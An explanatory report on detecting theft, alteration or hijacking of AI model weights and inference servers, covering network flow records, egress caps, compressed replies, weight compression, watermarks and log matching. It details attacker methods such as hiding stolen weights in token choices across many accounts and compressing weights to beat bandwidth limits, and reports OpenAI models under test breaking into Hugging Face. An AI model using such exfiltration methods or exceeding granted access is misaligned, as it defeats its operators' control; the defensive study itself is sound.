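# Detecting Compromise of AI Systems from Network Traffic, Inference and Model Weights

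## What it means to observe an AI system for signs of compromise

An AI system such as a chatbot consists of a trained model and the machines that run it. The model's weights are a very large set of numbers learned in training. Together with the architecture (the fixed plan of calculations), they determine the output for a given input. Inference means running the trained model on a new input to produce an output. Most people use such a model over the internet, while the company that provides it keeps the weights in its own data centres. An intruder may want to copy the weights, change them, or take over the machines. A defender has to detect this from evidence in network traffic, server logs, the model's responses and the weights themselves. The amount of evidence depends on the attack and ranges from a good deal to almost none.

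### From a file of numbers to a reply

The weights are first stored as a file, which runs to terabytes for the largest models (RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights*, 2024). Before the model can respond, the operator must load the file into the memory of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once. One GPU rarely has room for the whole file, so operators split the weights across several GPUs, which exchange results at set points in the calculation (*WarmServe*, 2025). A machine that holds weights in memory and produces responses is called an inference server.

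A user's prompt first reaches an API gateway, the server that receives outside requests and returns replies. The serving framework, which *LLM-Emu* (2026) places between the gateway and the code that drives the GPUs, admits and schedules requests and manages memory. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; three words make about four tokens. In the prefill phase, the GPUs process all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produce the first token of the reply. In the decode phase that follows, each further forward pass (a run of the calculation from input to output) adds one token until a special end marker appears.

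Servers group requests from many users into a batch and process them in a single forward pass, as *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) describes. The size of the batch can change the order in which a GPU adds numbers, and rounding then changes the results slightly. Two honest runs of the same prompt can therefore give different results, which makes a server's work harder to check. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem at length.

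A forward pass does not produce a word. It produces logits, one score for every token the model could possibly output next. A piece of software called the sampler turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token. With z_i for the logit of token i and T for a setting called temperature, the probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a model has three possible tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature T = 1, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. One common sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and takes the first token at which the running total of probabilities exceeds that number. A draw of 0.70 gives the second token, because the running total is 0.67 after the first token and 0.91 after the second. At T = 0.5, the first token's probability rises to about 0.87, so the same draw gives the first token.

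The software computes this random-looking draw from a number called the sampling seed. Anyone who has the weights, the prompt, the settings and the seed can work out which token should have come next, apart from rounding differences. The finished reply goes back through the API gateway and out onto the network. Data leaving a protected network is called egress, and a busy provider has a lot of it. Rinberg and colleagues describe hundreds of gigabytes flowing in and out each day.

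### Four kinds of compromise

An AI system is compromised when someone without authority has copied its model, altered it, replaced it with another, or gained control of the machines that serve it.

A thief who copies a model's weights doesn't change the original, so no test of the model can reveal the theft. But the thief has to get the data out, which security engineers call exfiltration, and that step can leave evidence. A customer can also train an imitation on thousands of the model's answers without access to the weights. RAND includes this mimicry in its study of theft, although the evidence for it is in the pattern of the customer's queries.

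An attacker can alter a deployed model in several places. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes intruders who feed bad examples to an automated retraining pipeline, or edit the weights on an inference server's disk or in its memory. It also describes an attacker who steals credentials for the registry, the central store from which servers fetch their models, and publishes a poisoned model there under the tag "latest". The application installs that model at its next restart. The change may be a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present.

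In a substitution, the approved weights stay intact but another model answers in their place. That model may be an intruder's, or a cheaper one that a hosting company runs while charging for the one the customer ordered. Substitution is hard to prove because the same openly published model performs differently at different hosting companies. Rinberg and colleagues attribute this to differences in prompt templates, numerical precision and serving software, all of which can arise without bad faith.

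An attacker who controls the inference server can do all of this and more, including reading customers' private prompts and rewriting replies. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) studies a less noticeable use of this control: steganography, or hiding a message inside ordinary-looking data. At each step, several next tokens are usually plausible, and the attacker picks among them so that the choices encode stolen data.

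A harmful or false reply is not by itself evidence of compromise. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development" and banned the accounts. Those users were misusing a model that had not been compromised. Uncompromised models also make mistakes, and their quality can drift as the inputs change. Zhang and colleagues list misuse, misinformation and drift as categories separate from poisoning and theft. The distinction matters because an operator can respond to misuse by closing an account and to errors by improving the model, but neither step fixes a hijacked server.

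### What makes a record useful

Observability is how well a defender can use the available records to tell a compromised system from an uncompromised one. It can be expressed as the probability of getting a given record from a compromised system divided by the probability of getting the same record from an uncompromised one. If this ratio is close to 1, the record is useless for telling the two apart, however detailed it is.

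Much of the data operators already collect is telemetry, the records a system emits about its own operation, and it mostly concerns speed and failures. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) divides a request into scheduling, prefill and decode, and operators commonly track the time to the first token, the total time and the number of errors. A hijacked server can do well on all these measures, and an attacker who wants to keep access has good reason to keep it fast. Performance and security monitoring do share some tools. Rinberg and colleagues note that a system which compares replies with what the model should have produced will flag bugs as well as attacks, so when it correctly detects a mismatch, the cause may be a software fault.

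The record must also be protected from the attacker, because whoever controls a server can alter the logs it writes. Rinberg and colleagues therefore have the API gateway, a separate machine, log every input, output and seed. Their guarantees depend on the assumption that programs can add entries to the log but nobody can alter old ones unnoticed. Attackers can also use forged telemetry to manipulate an AI system. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a coding assistant chooses software libraries according to reported success rates, and an attacker falsifies the reports so that it recommends a malicious library. Comparing the events sent with the events received can expose some forgeries.

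Next, the defender needs a description of what is normal. For a machine's set-up, RAND recommends frequent comparison with a "gold image", a saved copy of the approved configuration. For a model's replies, the defender can rerun the model on a trusted machine with the same seed to see what the replies should be. Rinberg and colleagues count this predictability as one of the defender's two main advantages, along with the large size of the weights. Users' requests are far less predictable, and no comparable reference exists for them.

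Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when malicious responses are rare. Suppose a service sends 10 million responses a day, 100 of them malicious, and a detector catches all 100 with a false-positive rate (the share of harmless responses it flags) of 1%. The security team would get about 100,000 false alarms a day, and only about 0.1% of all alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

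Small errors in reporting a detector's false-positive rate matter a great deal. The abstract of Rinberg and colleagues' paper gives a rate below 10⁻², or 1%, while the paper's list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, which is a hundred times lower. Their detector judges single tokens, but for a detector that judged ten million whole responses a day, a 1% rate would mean 100,000 false alarms a day and a 0.01% rate would mean 1,000.

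Naive rules have false alarm rates far above 1%. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues reran the replies of four openly available models on a trusted set-up and found at least one differing token in 41% to 87% of uncompromised replies. They also tried a stricter rule, which raised an alarm at the first token that the classifier of Rinberg and colleagues rated dangerous. This rule raised an alarm on at least 98% of harmless streams of 250 replies. Rinberg and colleagues had not said how to combine the token classifier's verdicts over time, so the result is stronger evidence against this rule than against the classifier.

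### Where each compromise could leave a trace

| Compromise | Traffic leaving the data centre | Serving of responses | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights copied | Unusual volume or destination | Logs of access to the file; odd token choices if the thief hides data in replies | None: the original is unchanged |
| Weights altered | Little, apart from the intruder's own connections | Changed answers, perhaps only on a rare trigger | Difference from the approved copy |
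| Another model substituted | Usually none | Answers or token probabilities that do not fit the claimed model | Mismatch, for a defender who can inspect what the server loaded |
| Inference server taken over | Connections to the attacker's machines | Replies that a trusted rerun does not reproduce; signs of tampering in system logs | None, unless the intruder also edits them |

An attack may leave these traces, but a careful attacker will try to avoid them. What observers can detect also depends on their access. A customer who suspects a hosting company of substituting a different model sees only the replies, not the weights.

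### Why the weights are said to matter most

RAND calls the weights an AI company's "crown jewels" because a model costs far more to train than to run. It cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models, while running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model.

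The thief also escapes the owner's controls. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, explains in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that monitoring at the API no longer helps once the model runs on someone else's machines, and that further training can remove the refusals the owner trained in. Rodriguez asks whether a stolen model loses its value once better ones appear. Nevo agrees that this matters in a race between countries, but says that someone who wants to do something terrible with the model can still do it, since the model remains just as capable. The owner also cannot recall a stolen copy. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

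Alteration is dangerous for a different reason: one poisoned file in the registry affects every server that loads it. This also applies to openly published models. Theft is not a concern for them because anyone may download the weights, but a company still needs to know that it is running the version it chose.

There is also a good case for watching more than a model's weights. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack in which an intruder with full control of a server edits the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or a setting that raises the scores of chosen tokens. The model then keeps favouring a tool that sends data out, although its weights are unchanged. Permissions can do as much harm as instructions. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that OpenAI's own models, under test in July 2026 with their refusals deliberately reduced, used stolen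 credentials and unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. None of that required anyone to steal OpenAI's weights. Attackers may also want the techniques behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that these can be worth years of progress to a rival and are harder to protect than weights because they sit in code, documents and people's heads.

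RAND's second reason for focusing on weights is tractability, since a large file on a few servers is easier to guard than an idea. That reason doesn't bear on how much harm a theft would do. The claim that weights matter most therefore looks weak for immediate damage, which an attacker can often cause with access and permissions alone. The claim is much stronger for lasting damage, because an operator who notices the problem can restore a system prompt, cancel a credential, or even reload a clean copy of altered weights, but nobody can undo the theft of a copy.

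How much protection the weights need depends on who might try to steal them, and RAND grades this protection in five security levels. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at SL2 can probably stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals. SL3 extends this to criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 to most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, and SL5 to most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". For monitoring, RAND asks for the gold-image comparison from SL3 and for hardware protection of the logs from SL4, where it no longer trusts software alone to keep an intruder out of them.

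## Network traffic: detecting stolen weights by volume and destination

A thief who copies weights over the network has to move terabytes of data through cables the defender controls. Defenders try to detect this transfer mostly by using records of which machines exchanged data, when, and how much. They can keep these records without reading the content.

### What network monitors record

The basic data source is the flow record, a summary that a router or switch writes for each exchange between two machines. It contains the two network addresses, the port numbers (which usually indicate the type of service), the start and end times, and the packet and byte counts. Flow records suit inference servers because these servers have few legitimate connections: to the API gateway, the registry that supplies the model, the other servers that hold parts of the weights, and the systems that collect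 telemetry. A defender can list those addresses and investigate any connection to an address not on the list.

Operators also log Domain Name System (DNS) queries, which a machine sends to find a site's numerical address before connecting to it by name. The log shows which names the machine looked up. An intruder can also use the queries to send data out, by writing a piece of it into each name. This works for a stolen password but works badly for weights, because a domain name holds only about 250 characters and a terabyte would take at least four billion queries.

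Packet inspection means checking the contents of packets, which requires the keys if the traffic is encrypted. An AI provider has the keys to its own gateway and can inspect replies there, but an intruder can encrypt the stolen data separately before sending it. The inspector then can't read the data, but may still notice that it doesn't look like a chatbot's reply. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a defender who checks that all outgoing traffic has the expected format, which forces the thief to hide the weights inside ordinary replies. However, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods from ordinary corporate networks may not be feasible at the data rates of an AI data centre.

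### What encryption leaves visible

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption that "https" websites use, hides a message's content but not its length, because the encrypted version is longer than the original by only a small, fixed amount. Chatbots usually stream their replies, sending tokens as the model produces them, so an eavesdropper sees packets whose sizes and timing depend on the reply.

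Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much this pattern reveals in *Whisper Leak*. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each version to a chatbot 100 times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They repeated this for 28 models, recorded the encrypted traffic, and trained classifiers to identify the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timing alone.

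Their score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, with recall, the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100%. McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%, but their results table shows only 12 above 98% and 17 above 97%. Either way, the classifier identified the topic very reliably from the encrypted traffic of most models in the test.

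They also projected the results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. They report 100% precision for 17 models at 5% to 20% recall, and for eight of these, precision is still 100% at 50% recall. Microsoft's own account of the work, *Whisper Leak* (2025), cautions that these are projections from limited test data. For four models, the projected precision drops from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall, and a single false alarm would explain the drop. If the researchers tested on a fifth of the unrelated questions, about 2,340, one false alarm among them scales up to 4.27 per 10,000. At 50% recall, there are on average 0.5 correct detections for every 10,000 unrelated conversations, so precision is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27), or 10.5%. A figure of 100% therefore probably means no false alarms among a few thousand unrelated conversations, which is too few to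 establish a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000.

By November 2025, OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and xAI had added protections. OpenAI and Microsoft add a random amount of meaningless text to each piece of a streamed reply. In the researchers' test, this lowered the classifier's score for one model from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft no longer considers the remaining risk practical.

The study is about eavesdropping on customers, but the same property of TLS helps a defender, because an intruder who encrypts stolen weights still can't hide how much data leaves, when it leaves, or where it goes next. But the new protections could make the defender's job harder. If a compromised server generates the random padding, the intruder can hide stolen data in it, since nobody expects the padding to make sense. A provider can avoid this by having the API gateway add the padding instead. McDonald and Bar Or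 also tested dummy packets, which typically doubled or tripled the traffic and would force a defender to let more data through.

### Why size helps the defender

Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. Their assumed model, roughly calibrated to GPT-4, has 1.8 trillion parameters (individual weights) at 16 bits each, or 3.6 terabytes in total. Stealing all the weights would mean moving as much data as 120 million of those users receive in a day.

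But a large provider does have about that many users, so its total output is not small compared with the weights. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post about how far a provider can compress its replies, estimates OpenAI's output at about 1 terabyte of text a day and the size of a leading model at about 1 terabyte. The output estimate contains an arithmetic error. It starts from a trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and multiplies by 2 bytes per token to get 500 gigabytes, when the product is 2 terabytes. Correcting this raises the estimate for OpenAI to about 4 terabytes a day. A reader commenting on the post suggested 1 to 10 terabytes a day for each data centre and 1 to 10 terabytes for the weights.

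If the weights are as large as a normal day's outgoing traffic, stealing them in one day would double that traffic, which flow records would plainly show. Stealing them over 100 days would add only 1% to each day's traffic, which ordinary changes in demand could easily hide. Defenders can also check the ratio of incoming to outgoing data. In the post's rough tally of API and agent use, about 20 AI safety researchers sent about 20 times as much data as they received, so a server that starts sending more than it receives is worth investigating.

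### Limiting how much can leave

A thief who sends the weights out slowly can escape detection, so another approach is to cap the total outgoing data instead of trying to spot the theft. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024), a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes this approach. If the total data that ever leaves the inference servers is smaller than the weights, nobody can steal the whole model over the network, even with complete control of every server.

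Whether a provider can run a business under such a limit depends on how much text the model generates over its lifetime. Greenblatt bases his estimate on the Chinchilla scaling rule, which recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. He argues that a company expecting use to far exceed this amount of training data would do better to spend more on training a better model. He therefore expects the lifetime use of a company's best model to be at most 10 to 100 times its training data, and perhaps much less. Also, most of the tokens a model processes are prompts, which don't have to leave the data centre. The argument is weaker for small, cheap models, because companies build them to generate huge amounts of text relative to their size.

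Greenblatt proposes reducing the output further by compressing it with a weaker model whose theft the company could tolerate. The strong model runs in an inner data centre, and an outer data centre deals with customers. The outer centre passes in the customer's prompt with an identifying number and a sampling seed. The inner centre generates the reply, compresses it and sends it to the outer centre, which decompresses it with its own copy of the weak model.

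The compression method is arithmetic coding, which uses fewer bits for more predictable tokens. If the weak model gives the next token a probability q, encoding it takes about −log₂ q bits. A token takes 1 bit if its probability is 0.5 and about 0.015 bits if its probability is 0.99. A weak model that closely imitates the strong one can therefore encode most of the reply in very few bits.

Greenblatt imagined a future GPT-6 with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book for every person on Earth, or 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens. At 0.1 bits per token, the books come to 10 terabytes, a tenth of the weights. Fabien Roger got below 1 bit per token with small models in an experiment that Greenblatt includes, but Greenblatt thought 0.1 unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would take up as much space as the weights, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

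The limit is simple to enforce. Greenblatt suggests splitting the light in the outgoing fibre-optic cable so that several independent devices can count the data, and using a cable that physically can't carry more than a set rate. The counters also have to allow for information that an intruder encodes in the timing of messages. Greenblatt, who wrote that he was not a security expert, put the chance that the scheme could cheaply rule out theft without a physical break-in at about 25%, and the chance that it would at least be a useful defence at about 60%.

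*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposes checking the content of outgoing text as well as its volume. A small, secret model measures how predictable the text is, since stolen weights look like random data. The filter could make many mistakes and still be useful. If it let through 100 megabytes of suspicious text a day, stealing 2 terabytes would take 20,000 days. Greenblatt replied that compression is better, because well-compressed text also looks random and would defeat the filter. A provider could still run the filter first and compress afterwards. Neither order stops a thief who hides data in sensible-looking sentences, although the thief can then send much less of it.

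### Compressing replies to tighten the limit

Two years later, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) measured how far replies can be compressed in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. With the openly available Mistral-7B as the weak model, arithmetic coding reduced real chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size. They then trained LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a model, for topics such as code or fiction. The right adapter reduced the size to 9%, and using a program to choose the adapter from the prompt alone gave 10%. On competition mathematics, asking the strong model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible and then compressing the rewrite gave 3% to 4%.

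*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, which accompanies the paper, converts these results into the time a theft would take. A service that sends 1 terabyte of uncompressed replies a day must allow enough traffic for a thief to take 1 terabyte of weights in one day. Arithmetic coding increases this to 5 days, the adapters to 10 and the rewriting to about 20. These figures assume that the thief uses the entire allowance and that normal replies stop, so a real theft would take longer.

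The post also gives a figure of 250 days, which depends on a much less reliable method. A small model drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it, a large model answers them, and the small model revises its draft. Only the ten answers, or 10 bits, have to leave the protected data centre. The team tested this with Anthropic's Claude Haiku as the small model and Claude Opus as the large one. Of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku alone could not, Haiku solved 23% to 72% on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones using this method.

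Much of that gain didn't come from Opus. On a set of school mathematics problems, Haiku recovered 23% when Opus answered its questions and 19% when it answered them itself. On algebra problems, Haiku did slightly better answering its own questions. In the main experiment, Opus also had the correct solution while answering, which a real service would not have. According to the post, the method isn't ready for use, so 10 to 20 days is the better guide to what compression can achieve.

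Even that requires some engineering, because the probabilities computed by the two copies of the weak model must match exactly, or the outer data centre will decode the wrong text. As the previous section explained, rounding differences between GPU runs make identical probabilities hard to guarantee.

### The bandwidth cap in the draft SL5 standard

The idea has since entered a draft security standard. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project that is writing a standard for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. The project has over 50 participants, including national security leaders, data centre operators and decision-makers at AI laboratories. The draft adapts SC-7(10), a control from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's general catalogue. The catalogue's wording, which Open Security Architecture reproduces,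 only requires an organisation to prevent the exfiltration of information and to run exfiltration tests at an interval it chooses.

The SL5 guidance is much more specific. It calls for a physical, hardware-enforced limit on the bandwidth leaving the protected areas that hold the weights, which works even if nobody notices the attempt. The guidance assumes that the model is much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and points to alternative controls where it is not. The estimates above make that assumption doubtful for a busy public service. A daily limit also merely delays a theft, since a 1-terabyte model can still be taken in ten days at 100 gigabytes a day. Only a limit on the lifetime total, as in Greenblatt's strongest version, prevents the theft altogether.

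According to *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Anthropic already uses egress limits as part of its defences.

### How long a theft would take

Brown and colleagues provide a way to calculate what a careful thief could achieve. Their thief has taken over an inference server and can read the weights, but can't walk into the building. The thief opens many customer accounts, asks ordinary questions and hides pieces of the weights in the replies. Every connection then goes to a paying customer, so a list of approved destinations is no help. The time in days is

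T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model in bits, and c is the fraction of that size left after the thief compresses the model. E is the output each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of the output that can carry hidden data. The formula works only if c is a fraction, and the paper's list of assumptions gives it as 1/32, although the paper's description of c as a "multiplicative reduction" might suggest a number such as 32.

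If the defender has the same probability p of discovering the thief on each day, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)^T.

In one example, a service sends only text. Its weights take up 2.88 × 10¹³ bits (M), and it sends each user 240,000 bits a day (E). The thief controls 200,000 accounts, or 0.2% of an assumed 100 million daily users, and can use a tenth of their output to carry the weights. The thief can therefore take 4.8 × 10⁹ bits, or 600 megabytes, each day. At that rate, stealing the uncompressed weights would take 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. Compressing them to 1/32 of their size (c) shortens the theft to 188 days. Brown and colleagues set the daily chance of detection (p) at 0.1%, which gives the thief a 0.2% chance of getting the uncompressed weights out and an 83% chance with compression.

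The result depends heavily on what the service sends, as the same formula shows for their other kinds of user:

| What an average user receives in a day | Data per user | Time without compression | Time with c = 1/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 30 kilobytes | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The text and one image | 1.5 megabytes | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Also 30 minutes of speech | 30 megabytes | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
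| Also 30 minutes of video | 1.2 gigabytes | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The video case is hypothetical. The last three rows assume that the thief can send data at high speed from the servers that hold the weights. A provider can prevent this by producing images, speech and video on separate machines and allowing only text to leave the language model's servers.

The detection probability, p, is little more than a guess, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge when they call it highly situational. If p were 1% instead of 0.1%, the thief's chance of success in the compressed text case would fall from 83% to 15%. The formula also leaves out an important trade-off by keeping p the same however many accounts the thief uses, when in practice 200,000 accounts should be easier to notice than 2,000. The defender can also try to reduce s by rerunning replies on a trusted machine.

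### How far a thief can compress the weights

Companies already compress models to make them cheaper to run, but the compressed model has to work immediately. A thief can accept a damaged model and repair it later with more training. Brown and colleagues tested how much this helps.

They divided each layer's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the nearest entry from a short list of typical patterns. They then compressed the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times. To restore the model, they rebuilt approximate weights from the lists and trained them on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data. The main test measured the accuracy of Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

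At 1.15 bits per parameter, the restored model scored 54.9%, against 56.5% for the original. A standard compression method at the same size scored 23.5%, no better than guessing, and so did a model with random weights after the same training, so the training alone can't explain the recovery. The paper calls the drop from the original's score a 1.6% reduction, though it is 1.6 percentage points, and it calls the compression 16-fold, though going from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 is about 14-fold. The labels in the results table also seem to be reversed, since "low compression" stands beside the smallest and least accurate version, but none of this changes the main finding.

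The results at other sizes are less favourable to the thief. At 0.58 bits per parameter, or 28-fold compression, the small model lost 8 points. The larger Qwen2-7B fell 22 points, from 70.5% to 48.5%, at about 1.5 bits, although it received only a twentieth as much repair training. The time calculation's value of 1/32 corresponds to 0.5 bits per parameter, which is more compressed than any result in this table. With the better-supported figure of 1.15 bits, the text-only theft takes 431 days and succeeds 65% of the time. A few lost points may also matter a lot to someone stealing a leading model, since its lead over models that anyone can download could be that small.

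The abstract claims compression of 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs". An earlier workshop paper by Brown and Mazeika, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, claimed only up to 16 times. The higher figures are extrapolations. Brown and colleagues suggest 160-fold compression for Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, but they measured only how far the compressed weights differed from the originals and never tested whether the model still worked. Larger models may compress better, which would be bad for defenders, but the Qwen2-7B result doesn't support that yet.

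### Making stolen weights harder to use or easier to trace

Brown and colleagues also tried three ways of changing the weights to hinder a thief. The simplest was extra training to make the weights less regular, which made them only 3% to 10% harder to compress.

Another defence is to keep changing the weights during a slow theft, so that pieces stolen on different days don't fit together. This is possible because different weights can do the same calculation. In the attention layers, where a model works out which earlier tokens matter, two matrices W_Q and W_K affect the attention scores only through the product W_Qᵀ W_K. The defender can pick any invertible matrix O and replace W_Q with O⁻ᵀ W_Q and W_K with O W_K without changing the product. But the thief can use the unchanged product to bring pieces from different days into a common form. Researchers recovered a working layer this way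 with little computation, but recovering a whole model proved much harder. The defence may therefore slow a thief down, but it can't be relied on to stop one.

Their preferred measure is a forensic watermark, which identifies a stolen copy after the theft. The owner makes tiny changes to randomly chosen weights in a layer to encode a 128-bit message recording where and when that copy was in use. An error-correcting code lets the owner read the message even if some bits have changed. Adding the watermark takes a tenth of a second on one GPU. After training the watermarked model on another 1.2 million tokens, the researchers could still read the message without error.

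Brown and colleagues report testing the watermark only against light training, and they say they didn't test deliberate attempts to remove it. A thief in their scenario would change the weights far more, because compression replaces all of them with approximations and the repair training in their experiment used a billion tokens. The owner also needs access to the suspect weights to read the watermark. It could help to show which data centre leaked a model that turns up for sale or download, but it doesn't help against a thief who runs the model in private.

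### Fast, intermediate and slow thefts

How much monitoring can achieve depends on how long the theft takes. In a fast theft, the weights are gone before a person can act. For example, an intruder who controls 10,000 servers might have each one send a ten-thousandth of the file at the same moment. Only an automatic limit can help in this case, because an alarm would only record what happened. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, long enough for staff to investigate an alarm and disconnect the servers. A slow theft takes so long, perhaps two years, that newer models will have overtaken the stolen one by the end.

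A bandwidth limit is meant to turn fast thefts into intermediate ones, and monitoring with a good response team is meant to turn intermediate thefts into slow ones. The limit needs some room for busy periods, so operators can allow short bursts but cap the daily total. A reader of the compression post objected that nobody would overlook a day on which every reply failed, so the real danger depends on how much a thief can take without disrupting the service. The objection is fair, and it means the worst-case figures are pessimistic, since a thief who can use only 10% of the allowance needs ten times as long.

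The claim that a slow theft hardly matters is the weak point, because an outdated model is as capable as it ever was, as Sella Nevo pointed out. A long theft can also succeed. If the chance of detection is 0.1% a day, a thief who needs two years has a 48% chance of finishing undetected. At 1% a day, that chance falls below 0.1%, so delay helps a company much more if it also looks hard for intruders.

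### Where counting bytes fails

Detection depends on where the defender measures traffic. If the 10,000 servers split a 1-terabyte model evenly, each would send only 100 megabytes, which an alarm on a single machine could easily miss. The full terabyte still has to pass through the data centre's outgoing connection, so a limit there catches transfers that the separate alarms miss. The same is true of the 200,000 accounts in Brown and colleagues' example, each of which receives only 3 kilobytes of hidden data a day. But if a company runs the same model in ten data centres, each with its own limit, a thief can take ten times as much unless the company adds up the traffic from all of them.

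No practical limit on outgoing traffic can stop the theft of small secrets. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* describes an organisation running a public model with a private LoRA adapter of 100 megabytes. If the organisation normally sends 1 gigabyte a day, a thief using all of that traffic could steal the adapter in 2.4 hours, or in a day if replies were compressed to a tenth of their size. Stealing a one-kilobyte password or system prompt would take less than a tenth of a second at the uncompressed rate. The valuable techniques that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worry about can also be short enough to fit in an ordinary message. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues acknowledge that compression can even help the thief in such cases, because it packs more stolen information into each bit.

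Network monitoring can't detect an insider who carries the weights out on a storage device. Brown and colleagues leave this case out of their calculation, and Greenblatt would address it with guards, searches and building design. He proposes a data centre with a single entrance, where staff work in groups that watch each other and pass through scanners on the way out. He thinks forcing a thief to attempt a physical theft would already be a big win.

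An intruder can also do harm without moving the model off the servers. Greenblatt notes that someone who controls the servers could run the model there for their own purposes, and the answers would be a tiny part of the outgoing traffic. Altering the weights may require no outgoing data. Inference servers routinely download files of several terabytes from the registry, so a poisoned model looks the same as a normal update in the flow records. To tell the two apart, the defender has to find out who published the file or compare it with the approved copy.

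## Server, account and access logs, and what recent incidents show about them

A flow record can show that a server downloaded several terabytes from the registry, but not which program requested the file, who published it, or what happened to it next. Operators look for this information in request logs, host records, and the access logs of the store that holds the weights. An intruder may appear in only one of these.

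### What each record contains

The API gateway writes the request log, which typically records the customer's account, the time, the prompt and reply, and the number of tokens in each. This log is the place to look for customers who abuse the service. It does not show a thief copying the weight file from a disk, because that copy never passes through the gateway.

Host records come from the operating system of the inference server. A program must make a system call to open a file, start another program or connect to the network, and the operating system can record each call. Operators can also record calls to the GPU, such as those that load code onto it or copy data out of its memory. Unlike flow records, host records include the name of the program behind each connection. This helps operators distinguish normal activity, such as a serving program fetching a model from the registry at start-up,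 from abnormal activity, such as a program that nobody installed reading the weight file and then connecting to an outside address.

Zhang and colleagues list events on a model server that should trigger an alarm. If a debugging tool attaches to the serving program, someone may be altering the model in memory. If a privileged user writes to the model files, someone may be altering the model on disk. If someone changes the settings that tell the server which model file to load, they may be substituting another model.

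The registry's access log lists each download, each publication and each change of a label such as "latest", along with the account responsible. Zhang and colleagues propose raising an alarm whenever an account other than the automated build system's publishes to the registry. That rule should produce few false alarms in a company that publishes only through its build system, and more with every exception the company allows. The log can reveal theft from the registry and the distribution of a poisoned file to every server. It covers only the registry, so a thief who copies weights from a running server's memory adds no entry, because the server had already downloaded them legitimately.

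### Matching the records of a theft

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a malicious insider who uses compromised credentials to download the latest weights directly from the registry. The download doesn't appear in the request log because the insider never used the API. The registry log records it, but with valid credentials.

They suggest looking for three signs. The first is a download far larger than a routine lookup of a model's name or version. The second is an unusual promotion of an unreleased model to production, where it may be easier to steal. The third is a jump in outgoing traffic soon after an account has read a large amount of registry data.

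None of these proves much alone, since servers download whole models whenever they restart and engineers promote new versions as part of their job. The evidence comes from joining the records on their shared fields of account, machine and time. Suppose the registry log shows that an engineer's account downloaded 1 terabyte at 2:10 in the morning. The analyst finds the machine that received it, checks its host records for the program that saved the file, and then checks the flow records for a transfer of similar size to outside storage. A match would be suspicious because few harmless jobs download a terabyte and send that much to outside storage the same night.

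A rough calculation suggests that matching the three signs could prevent most false alarms. If each sign appears by chance in 1% of hours, an alarm on a single sign goes off falsely about 88 times a year. If the signs were independent, all three would coincide by chance in one hour in a million, or less than once a century. In practice they are not independent, because large downloads, promotions and heavy traffic all occur on the day a company releases a model. The analyst therefore also needs the release calendar.

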